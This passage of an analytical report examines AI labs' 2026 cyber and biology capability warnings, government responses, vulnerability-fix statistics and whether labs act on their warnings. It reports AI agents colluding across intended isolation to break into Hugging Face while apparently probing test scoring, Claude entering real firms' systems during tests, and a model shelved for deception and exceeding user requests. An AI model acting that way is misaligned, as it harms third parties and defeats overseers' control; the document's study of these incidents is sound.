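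Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had not published Mythos's false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. This matters because checking reports takes skilled people time. If a tool raises 10,000 alarms and 1,000 are genuine, 9,000 checks are wasted. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said that Mythos raised relatively few false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, and is more confident in this advantage over older models than in any ability to find more flaws. These reports are encouraging, but a published rate across many projects would be stronger evidence.

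The capabilities could be real without causing the predicted wave of attacks. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that intruders rarely need zero-day vulnerabilities, because stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws usually get them in. This weakens the inference that thousands of zero-days would lead to thousands of disasters. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's warning, in its technical post, that Mythos could also turn the public record of a known flaw into a working attack, and so make old flaws more dangerous too.

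Jack Clark's prediction that other companies would match Mythos within months has held up well. GPT-5.5 equalled the first Mythos result on "The Last Ones" but trailed Mythos at writing attacks, and by September OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical. Logan Graham's estimate of six to 18 months was, if anything, too long.

### How to check a finding that is still secret

The hashes that Anthropic published in April allow a later check because a hash function always turns the same document, whatever its length, into the same string of fixed length, for example 256 binary digits. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string.

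Trial and error would not work either. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings of 256 binary digits. A trillion computers that each tried a trillion documents per second would test about 3 × 10⁴⁰ documents in a billion years.

A lab can use this to commit itself to a finding without revealing it:

1. The lab writes a report on the flaw, adds a long random string and computes the hash of the two together.
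2. It publishes the hash and keeps the rest secret while the software's maintainers work on a repair.
3. After the repair, it publishes the report and the random string.
4. Anyone can run the same hash function on them and compare the result with the hash from step 2.

The random string matters when a report is short or predictable, because an attacker could otherwise hash one guess after another until something matched.

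A match shows only that the lab had the report when it published the hash. The flaw might still be trivial or imaginary, or a human researcher might have found it. To rule those out, someone has to test the flaw on an old copy of the software and check the lab's records of how it was found. A lab could also publish hashes of many doubtful findings and later reveal only the good ones. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes whose reports are still unpublished long after any reasonable deadline for a fix. If Anthropic eventually published the report behind every hash, outsiders could check them and calculate much of the error rate that Khlaaf wanted.

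### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face is the warning with the best outside confirmation. Hugging Face had itself reported the intrusion, and OpenAI then let three independent researchers into its offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

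The investigators worked for METR, two as staff and one on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's own report or a related break-in to its internal systems.

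These limits mean some details could be wrong, but the main claim is unlikely to be. The incident is also relevant to UK AISI's uncertainty about real targets, because Hugging Face was a working company, not a simulation. The comparison is loose because the break-in involved hundreds of cooperating agents, and they were OpenAI's models, not Mythos. One successful break-in is also little evidence of how well another company's defences would hold up.

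In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that the company found a fourth case in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four cases occurred in tests from the same outside supplier. The supplier told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a mistake had connected it to the internet.

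The omission looks like an honest mistake, because a lab that wanted to advertise its model's power would not leave out a break-in on purpose. Anthropic found the mistake only because an outside group was about to look at the same records. Similar mistakes may go unnoticed at labs where no outside group checks the records.

### When the lab says the risk is low

Labs also publish reassurances, and those can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month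 gap in its automated filters.

In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the misalignment risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

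The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such criticism to appear, but because it held a veto, readers cannot tell whether it would have allowed a harsher review.

In November METR published a second review of the risk that AI will automate AI research, this time with much better access (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have warned too little or too late here.

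This counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates every danger. It is easier to reconcile with a narrower suspicion, that a lab gains most by describing its models as extremely capable and its control over them as adequate, since customers like both messages. METR's reviews cast more doubt on Anthropic's confidence in its safety measures than UK AISI's tests cast on the company's claims about hacking.

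### Which claims held up

| Warning | The ability | The predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | **Borne out.** It wrote fluent text that was hard to detect | **Overstated** for this model. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, though attackers used later chatbots for phishing |
| Coming models will reach High in biology, June 2025 | **Unresolved.** OpenAI applied the label as a precaution. Mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory | **Unresolved.** Anthropic says it has blocked potential attempts at misuse |
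| AI did 80–90% of an espionage campaign, November 2025 | **Unresolved.** Claude did much of the work, but people built the framework and checked the results, and the public evidence is too thin to test the figure | **Borne out** on Anthropic's account, which includes attacks on about thirty organisations |
| Mythos can exploit flaws far better than earlier models, April 2026 | **Borne out** by UK AISI's tests and Epoch AI's comparison, though not against well-defended networks | **Unresolved.** Intruders often have easier ways in |
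| Mythos is far better at finding flaws, April 2026 | **Unresolved.** It is very good, but its lead over cheaper models with the same budget is unclear | **Unresolved**, for the same reason |
| Rivals will match Mythos within months, April 2026 | **Largely borne out** by GPT-5.5 and Astra | **Unresolved** |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | **Borne out** by independent investigators | **Borne out.** The victim was a real company |
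| A swarm of AI agents may be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, September 2026 | **Unresolved** until at least March 2027 | **Unresolved** |

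## Did the warnings make anyone better prepared?

An accurate warning can still leave everyone as vulnerable as before. People may only pay attention to it. Officials may go further and issue advice, and organisations may then commit money and staff. But a system becomes safer only when somebody fixes a flaw or closes a route that an attacker could have used. There is some evidence of all four responses to the Mythos announcement, and much less evidence of responses to OpenAI's biology forecast.

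### What governments did about Mythos

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met with American banks in April and discussed whether someone could use Mythos for data breaches large enough to damage the financial sector, according to a Financial Times report that White cites in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. The meeting is evidence that officials and banks were paying attention, but a private warning could probably have had the same effect, since there are only a few very large banks, Anthropic had already briefed senior officials, and JPMorganChase was a Glasswing partner.

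British ministers moved on to advice within eight days of the launch. In an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, made three requests:

- Boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at their next meeting, and firms should rehearse their response to a serious incident.
- Firms should get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basics such as updates, passwords and backups.
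- Firms should follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and join its free service for alerting organisations to possible attacks.

The ministers acknowledged that these were the usual measures against ordinary attacks. But every firm could take them, whereas most of the Glasswing announcement contained nothing an ordinary firm could act on.

The ministers' letter named Mythos, so the launch clearly influenced it. But their evidence came largely from UK AISI, which had run its own tests of the model. AISI estimated that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, or growing eightfold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. The government could have written much the same letter after a private warning, provided Anthropic let it describe the model. Businesses would still have needed a public document, but someone other than the company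 selling the model could have published it.

On 21 April, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, telling them to assess the risks from advanced AI and take appropriate measures, and promising to check their progress (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). That promise makes the operators more likely to spend on security, because they have legal security duties. Ofcom relied on UK AISI's published evaluation and the ministers' letter, and it knows which companies it regulates. It could have sent operators the same letter if the government had passed on a private warning.

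Ofcom and the ministers described the same test differently. The ministers wrote that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at attack than earlier models, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. A telecoms company that received both letters could reasonably wonder how urgent the matter was. The company could check the two descriptions only because UK AISI had published its results, which fit the ministers' wording better.

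California's response depended most on publication. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin dated 28 April, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) told public bodies and their partners to immediately require more than a password to log in, change default passwords and secure administrators' accounts. For the next 30 to 90 days, it advised them to patch critical flaws faster, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move around freely, and improve their records of the software they run.

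Cal-CSIC's bulletin cited Anthropic's published report on Mythos, two security companies and Reuters, but no test of its own. It dated the launch to 14 April, a week after the actual date, though the mistake does not affect its advice. Cal-CSIC also collects incident reports under SB 53, so its staff may have known more than they could cite. But on the evidence in the bulletin, private notice would have been enough only if Anthropic had briefed California and presumably every other state whose officials had no access to the model.

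The bulletin repeated Anthropic's sales pitch as well as its warning, without any apparent prompting from the company. Cal-CSIC, a state agency, wrote that models like Mythos could review code, help rank flaws and hunt for intruders, at a time when few public bodies could obtain Mythos.

In June, CISA (2026) went beyond advice and ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly, while letting them put off low-risk ones. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *100.000 CVEs* that the deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. For the most dangerous flaws, agencies have three days and must also check for signs of intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

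CISA gave a general reason for the order. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency cited AI's effect on the number of known flaws and on the time available to fix them. CISA had known about Mythos from private briefings since before the launch, so the announcement may have added little. But CISA made the order public, and an official told AFCEA, an association for defence and government technology specialists, that the agency publishes its directives because it wants organisations outside its authority to follow them.

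| Response in 2026 | Evidence officials used | Level | Would private notice have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting, April | Not public | Attention | Probably |
| UK ministers' letter, 15 April | UK AISI's own test | Advice | Yes, if Anthropic let ministers describe the model |
| Ofcom's letter, 21 April | UK AISI's published test and the ministers' letter | Advice, with a promise to follow up | Yes, if the government passed it on |
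| California's bulletin, 28 April | Published sources | Advice | Only if Anthropic had briefed the states |
| CISA's directive, 10 June | The general effect of AI on software flaws | Binding order | Probably |

### Money and staff

Advice is easy to issue, and there is much less evidence that it led anyone to commit money or staff. Anthropic's donations and usage credits helped, but they came from the lab, not from the people it had warned. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June must have committed some staff, since each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic has not said how many people that took.

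Governments had mixed records. CISA was short of staff and faced further cuts. Kendall and Jarvis pointed to a cybersecurity bill and a coming national action plan, but the bill was already before Parliament. In California, Cal-CSIC admitted that public bodies would find it hard to adapt at the pace they receive resources. A town council could accept every recommendation in the bulletin but lack the staff to carry them out. Cal-CSIC listed help for poorly funded organisations as a longer-term aim.

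### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic said that by early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. Outsiders can track Anthropic's reports to open-source projects through its public dashboard and ledger of findings, but cannot see most of what the partners repaired in their own products.

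The security company VulnCheck has used that ledger to test whether the project deserved its publicity, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the number of repairs "a staggering failure". By 2 November Anthropic had marked only 217 flaws as fixed. It had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they had been told about.

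Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found a less dismal figure on the dashboard, which also counts flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they haven't replied to Anthropic.

| Anthropic's open-source findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
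| Flaws reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a fix | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

Using 629 instead of 217 raises the share fixed to about 12%. Some maintainers had little time to make fixes, because Anthropic added well over half of the ledger's entries after 8 September. The count also excludes any fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own software. As Cornelißen notes, VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ended its review with an advertisement, so the critic also has a commercial interest.

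These corrections weaken the criticism but don't eliminate it. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity flaws remained undisclosed more than 90 days after it had reported them, past its own deadline. The main change for users of that software since April is that more people know about the flaws.

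Anthropic has partly answered the complaint that it published no error rate. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be genuine, but they checked only about 17% of the total, and the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not want to fix. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that a shortage of people to check findings was holding it back, so it has begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of Anthropic's recent reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity.

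Microsoft's record looks much better. Its October update fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than the company fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). November's update fixed another 1,093, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month. The company credits AI for the increase.

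In April the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent updates. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft's monthly vulnerability count stayed at about 100 until June, so anyone who followed the advice had roughly two months to arrange for more staff to test and install updates. This is one of the few cases in which official advice was early and specific enough to act on, and proved correct.

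A released fix protects only the people who install it. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that counting fixes can also mislead, because attackers can exploit some flaws much more easily than others. Repairing 1,000 flaws that nobody would have exploited achieves less than repairing one that a ransomware gang was about to find.

Anthropic reports that as models improve, different people increasingly find the same flaws. That makes repairing the flaws more valuable, since an attacker with a similar model might have found them too. But it reduces the credit due to Glasswing, because another defender might soon have reported them anyway.

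### What attackers did

VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. According to Cornelißen, the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws has therefore risen with the total, to 1,363 so far this year.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is also an unreliable measure. More organisations can now register flaws in the public catalogue, which increases the number published without affecting how many are exploited. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, refuses to calculate the share for this reason. Counts of exploited flaws avoid this problem, and Cisco's Talos research unit and Google, which also track exploitation, both found that these counts had risen. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's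 figures.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published, by Talos's count | A year earlier | October 2026 | Up 105% |
| Additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws, by Talos's count | A year earlier | October 2026 | Up 37% |
| Flaws exploited per month, by Google's count | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 in January–August 2026 | Up 71% |
| Zero-days exploited per month, by Google's count | 8 in 2025 | 11 in January–August 2026 | Up 38% |
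| Median time from publication to exploitation, by VulnCheck's count | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 | Down 33% |

The fall from 120 days to 80 supports the warning in Anthropic's technical post that attackers would turn published flaws into working attacks faster. A company that takes 100 days to install updates would have finished before the typical attacker had a working attack in 2025, but not in 2026.

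Attacks have not surged along with discoveries of new flaws. Defenders may have fixed the dangerous flaws in time. Attackers may also have had little use for new ones, since they can use the same few against many targets. Talos points out that CISA's list of exploited flaws counts flaws, not break-ins, and that CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, so some of this autumn's flaws may still be added.

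VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the number would have been about six. But an effective defensive project should also produce a low count, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. Many of the flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. The low count could therefore mean either that the project worked or that the danger was exaggerated.

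### What followed the biology forecast

OpenAI's June 2025 forecast had less visible results. The July summit is evidence that people paid attention and perhaps gave advice, but it would be stronger evidence of preparedness if participants could point to a decision they made because of the summit. OpenAI and other investors later put money into Valthos and Red Queen Bio. These investments provided money and staff, but again much of the impetus came from the lab that had issued the warning.

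Screening of DNA orders is the best place to look for safer systems, because OpenAI asked for it and outsiders can measure it. Researchers could send DNA companies test orders for harmless sequences that should trigger a check, and compare how many got through before and after the forecast. Even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to OpenAI, since its post asked companies and governments to build on an existing executive order. AI labs later sent Congress a joint letter about synthetic DNA, which suggests that they did not think existing measures were enough.

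OpenAI's June 2026 biodefence plan mentions DNA screening only in passing. Its five actions are to give trusted defenders access to advanced models, speed up work on vaccines and treatments, build early-warning systems, improve diagnosis and response, and measure the results. OpenAI had already begun some of this through its programmes for sharing GPT-Rosalind with governments and biodefence developers.

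Most of the rest is promises to "support" or "help" others. OpenAI wrote that people should judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warnings and faster scientific responses, which is the right standard. But the plan contains no starting figures, targets or dates, so it would be hard to say in 2027 whether OpenAI had met that standard. The plan is better evidence that OpenAI still took the subject seriously after a year than that anyone was safer.

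The absence of attacks also will not show whether the warnings improved preparedness. Suppose a serious biological attack happens on average once every 20 years. The chance of 18 months without one is about 93%. If preparations had halved that rate, the chance would be about 96%, so 18 months without an attack would be almost as likely without the preparations as with them.

### The public as an audience

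People can reduce their risk of being hacked by turning on automatic updates, using a second step when logging in, keeping backups, and distrusting unexpected messages that ask for money or passwords. None of this requires knowing what Mythos can do. Someone whose computer updates itself received Microsoft's October fixes without reading any warnings. Microsoft has also extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, which probably helps households with older computers more than any system card does.

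A citizen can do much less about engineered pathogens, since individuals can't screen DNA orders. Voters can press politicians to fund pathogen detection or require screening, but they need to know what to ask for, and OpenAI's 2025 post was vague about that. Politicians have noticed warnings about AI in general. Bernie Sanders cited them in support of a ban on superintelligence, which would be a very different response from the one OpenAI asked for.

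The polls and experiments already described measure what people believe, not what they do, so at most they show an effect on attention. Researchers could test whether a capability warning leads to preparation by showing one to a random half of a large group and checking a month later how many people in each half had turned on automatic updates. Asking people who remembered the warning whether they prepared would be less informative, because people who follow security news are probably more careful to begin with.

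### Harms of publicity

Publicity could help attackers by revealing what AI can do or, much more dangerously, the details of a flaw. According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike found that when code demonstrating an attack was public, 88% of the attacks began within 48 hours of its publication. Anthropic withheld such details in April. The rise in exploitation is poor evidence that its announcement inspired attackers, because the 2026 figures include the months before the launch.

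The announcement might still have made the model a target. Cal-CSIC described reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside supplier in April. Anthropic said it had cut off their access and had no other such concerns. The leak in March had already made the model famous, so the announcement cannot be the only cause of any interest in stealing it.

From January 2027 Anthropic will accept more risk of this kind by normally giving maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance each day of independently discovering an unpublished flaw, the chance of discovery within 90 days is about 9%. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, the chance of discovery rises to about 60% over 90 days, compared with 26% over 30 days.

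But the shorter period helps only if maintainers fix the flaw in time, because publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker. Arora and colleagues found that publication made vendors patch faster, but an unpaid volunteer with a backlog may not be able to work faster. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and says it will supply a patch where possible, agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports, and allow longer for software that is hard to update.

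Alarm fatigue is already a risk for the people who handle patches. Talos found that attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release. Corporate teams often have to test updates before installing them, and a team that treats every alarm as urgent will soon stop treating any as urgent. By mid-October 2026, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year, and a security researcher quoted by Krebs advised companies to fix those first. CISA's directive also prioritizes exploited flaws. Talos expects the number of reported flaws to fall once AI has worked through the backlog of old code, so the strain may be temporary.

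The lab's exaggerations can cause fatigue too. According to an analysis cited by VulnCheck and reported by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who has wasted time on a "critical" flaw that turned out to be minor has good reason to respond less quickly to the next report. VulnCheck's scorn for Glasswing suggests that Anthropic has lost some credibility with people whose attention it will need for the next warning.

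Maintainers have also borne most of the misdirected effort. Since late October, curl has accepted private reports only of high- and critical-severity flaws and has asked people to report lesser ones in public, where more volunteers can help. More than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years fell below that threshold. Businesses that followed the British ministers' advice ran little risk of wasting money, because backups and better passwords are worth having even if Mythos was overhyped. An organisation that bought AI security tools because of the publicity, before taking those basic steps, ran a greater risk.

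### How far cause can be shown

The launch clearly caused some of the attention and advice. Officials in London and Sacramento named Mythos within three weeks, and it is hard to imagine them writing the same documents that month if Anthropic had told nobody. But private notice followed by a government statement could have had much the same effect on most of them.

It is harder to credit the warning for repairs because Anthropic issued it alongside a programme that gave defenders access to the model, Mythos. Mosk's findings suggest that this access led firms to disclose more flaws. Microsoft was a launch partner, and its surge in disclosures began two months after the announcement. But Anthropic could have given its partners the same access under a confidentiality agreement, without a public warning, and they could have made the same repairs.

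The public warning may have had more effect on organisations outside the programme. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only about 0.5% of the flaws catalogued in 2026, but a VulnCheck researcher told The Register that AI was behind most of the increase. Other people using AI tools therefore found most of the additional flaws. Anthropic's technical post had urged defenders to start looking for flaws with models already on sale. Some may have started because of the post, though others would have done so anyway as the tools improved and competitors released stronger models.

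To separate the two groups, researchers would need to know when and why each organisation began searching with AI. A sudden increase in April among organisations without access to Mythos would suggest that the warning prompted them, while a steady rise that began before the March leak would suggest that better tools did. Google's figures show that monthly disclosures more than doubled between the start of the year and August, but researchers cannot tell from a worldwide total who started searching because of something they had read.

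## Do labs act as if they believe their warnings?

A lab's conduct is evidence that it believes a warning only if a lab that did not believe the warning would have acted differently. Turning away paying customers is therefore stronger evidence than publishing an essay about the risks of AI.

Labs mostly warn that a model is dangerous without safeguards, and a lab can believe that and still sell the model with safeguards. Selling AI therefore doesn't by itself show that a lab disbelieves its warnings. Better evidence comes from cases where a lab gave up sales or speed it could have kept, or dropped a precaution that its own warnings seemed to call for.

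### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet on several tests of programming, which is one of the main things its customers pay for. The company still limited access to about 50 organisations, and presumably lost sales by doing so. This is good evidence that it believed the model was dangerous, though not conclusive, because scarcity can make a product more attractive and Anthropic may have been short of computing power.

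Anthropic said that its safety framework did not require the decision. Critics took this as proof that the framework no longer restrains the company. They argue that the framework's third version, unlike its predecessors, cannot block a release. They also point out that the model given to partners lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and that giving 50 organisations access through three large cloud services is a substantial commercial release. Defenders reply that security teams have to ask about attacks to prevent them. In their view, Anthropic found a specific danger that its framework did not cover and was more careful than it had promised to be.

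No rule forced Anthropic to withhold the model, so its decision is better evidence of what its managers believed in April than compliance with a rule would have been. The lack of a rule also makes the decision a poor guide to what they will do next time, when a rival may be closer or the company may need the money more.

Anthropic also never meant the restriction to last. It said in April that it eventually wanted users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it called Mythos-class. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Fable 5 passes sensitive hacking requests to a weaker model, and that by Anthropic's count its safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

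Less than a month before that release, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to make models like Mythos generally available. The new safeguards may have been almost ready in May, or Anthropic may have lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing how the safeguards performed in both months.

By October, qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to models including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters than ordinary customers face. Vetting these customers takes staff and turns some buyers away, so a lab that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to do it. But software companies also sort customers into tiers to charge them different prices, and those tiers would look much the same to outsiders. Anthropic had a fair reason to loosen its restrictions, too. Jack Clark had predicted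 that rivals would match Mythos within months, after which withholding Anthropic's version from defenders would protect fewer people.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped or slowed its work several times since the Hugging Face break-in. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also pausing training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety.

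The August pause was so short that it is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, and wondered how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced it. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had launched the model and, because demand was so heavy, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A sceptic could say that OpenAI announced a pause and then launched roughly on its original schedule, but the company has published no earlier launch date to check this against.

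OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that monitoring the company's models would use roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A company that was short of computers and did not believe its own warnings would want to use that computing power to serve customers. But OpenAI had other reasons to monitor its models, since another break-in could bring more lawsuits whether or not its managers feared a catastrophe.

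In late September, OpenAI paused training again amid mounting reports of AI agents going rogue (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). Two days after the pause became public, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond users' requests without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

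This decision looks less like advertising than the Mythos launch does. OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a model that deceives people is bad publicity. But deception and disobedience are also ordinary product defects. A business would not want an agent that exceeded its instructions when handling the accounts, so a lab with no fear of catastrophe might have shelved the model too. A lab that replaces its models every few months also loses less by skipping one.

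Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do (罗 (2026), in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*). That could be the most expensive decision of all, but it could also have cost nothing if OpenAI was not ready to sell or expected a better price later. OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a sale in June, but such a filing does not commit a company to a date.

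### The fortnight in June

Critics point to June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. A paper from Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries. The company released Fable 5 the day before Dario Amodei demanded binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body with the power to slow development. Meanwhile, Anthropic raised the weekly limits on its programming tool by 50%, and OpenAI offered business customers two free months of Codex.

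The launch and the statement were a little further apart for OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, in late April. More importantly, the launches are weak evidence that either lab was insincere. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together, but saw no point in doing so alone, would have kept releasing models until the others agreed, and so would a lab that was only pretending. The Next Web makes the better point that a lab gives up nothing by calling for international coordination. The June statements are therefore only weak evidence that the labs were sincere.

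### Asking for laws and opposing them

Binding rules could cost a lab far more than an essay, so support for them might reveal more. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes what they would involve:

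- Labs would assess the risks of models they are training or using internally, as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the most advanced models and could block a release or even a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- A "speed limit" would make labs wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
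- An agency would stop models that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

Some of these rules would affect Anthropic early and severely. With one of the strongest models, Anthropic would be among the first labs to reach any capability threshold, and a government able to block training could stop Anthropic's most valuable project. Amodei also wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A lobbyist trying only to protect Anthropic would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

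There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic would gain if the rules held back its rivals, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The laws may also never pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and President Trump has called the threats to humanity a "hoax" (Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*). Suppose a law would cost a lab $10 billion, and the lab's support raises its chance of passing from 5% to 6%. That support costs the lab $100 million on average, which a company of Anthropic's size might be willing to spend on its reputation.

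The steps Anthropic has taken before any law requires them are more convincing. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it has begun working with them. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to build others. Amodei suggested a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he proposed. Fourteen days is still a meaningful delay when labs measure their leads in months, but the difference between the two figures gives a rough idea of how cautious the company is willing to be on its own.

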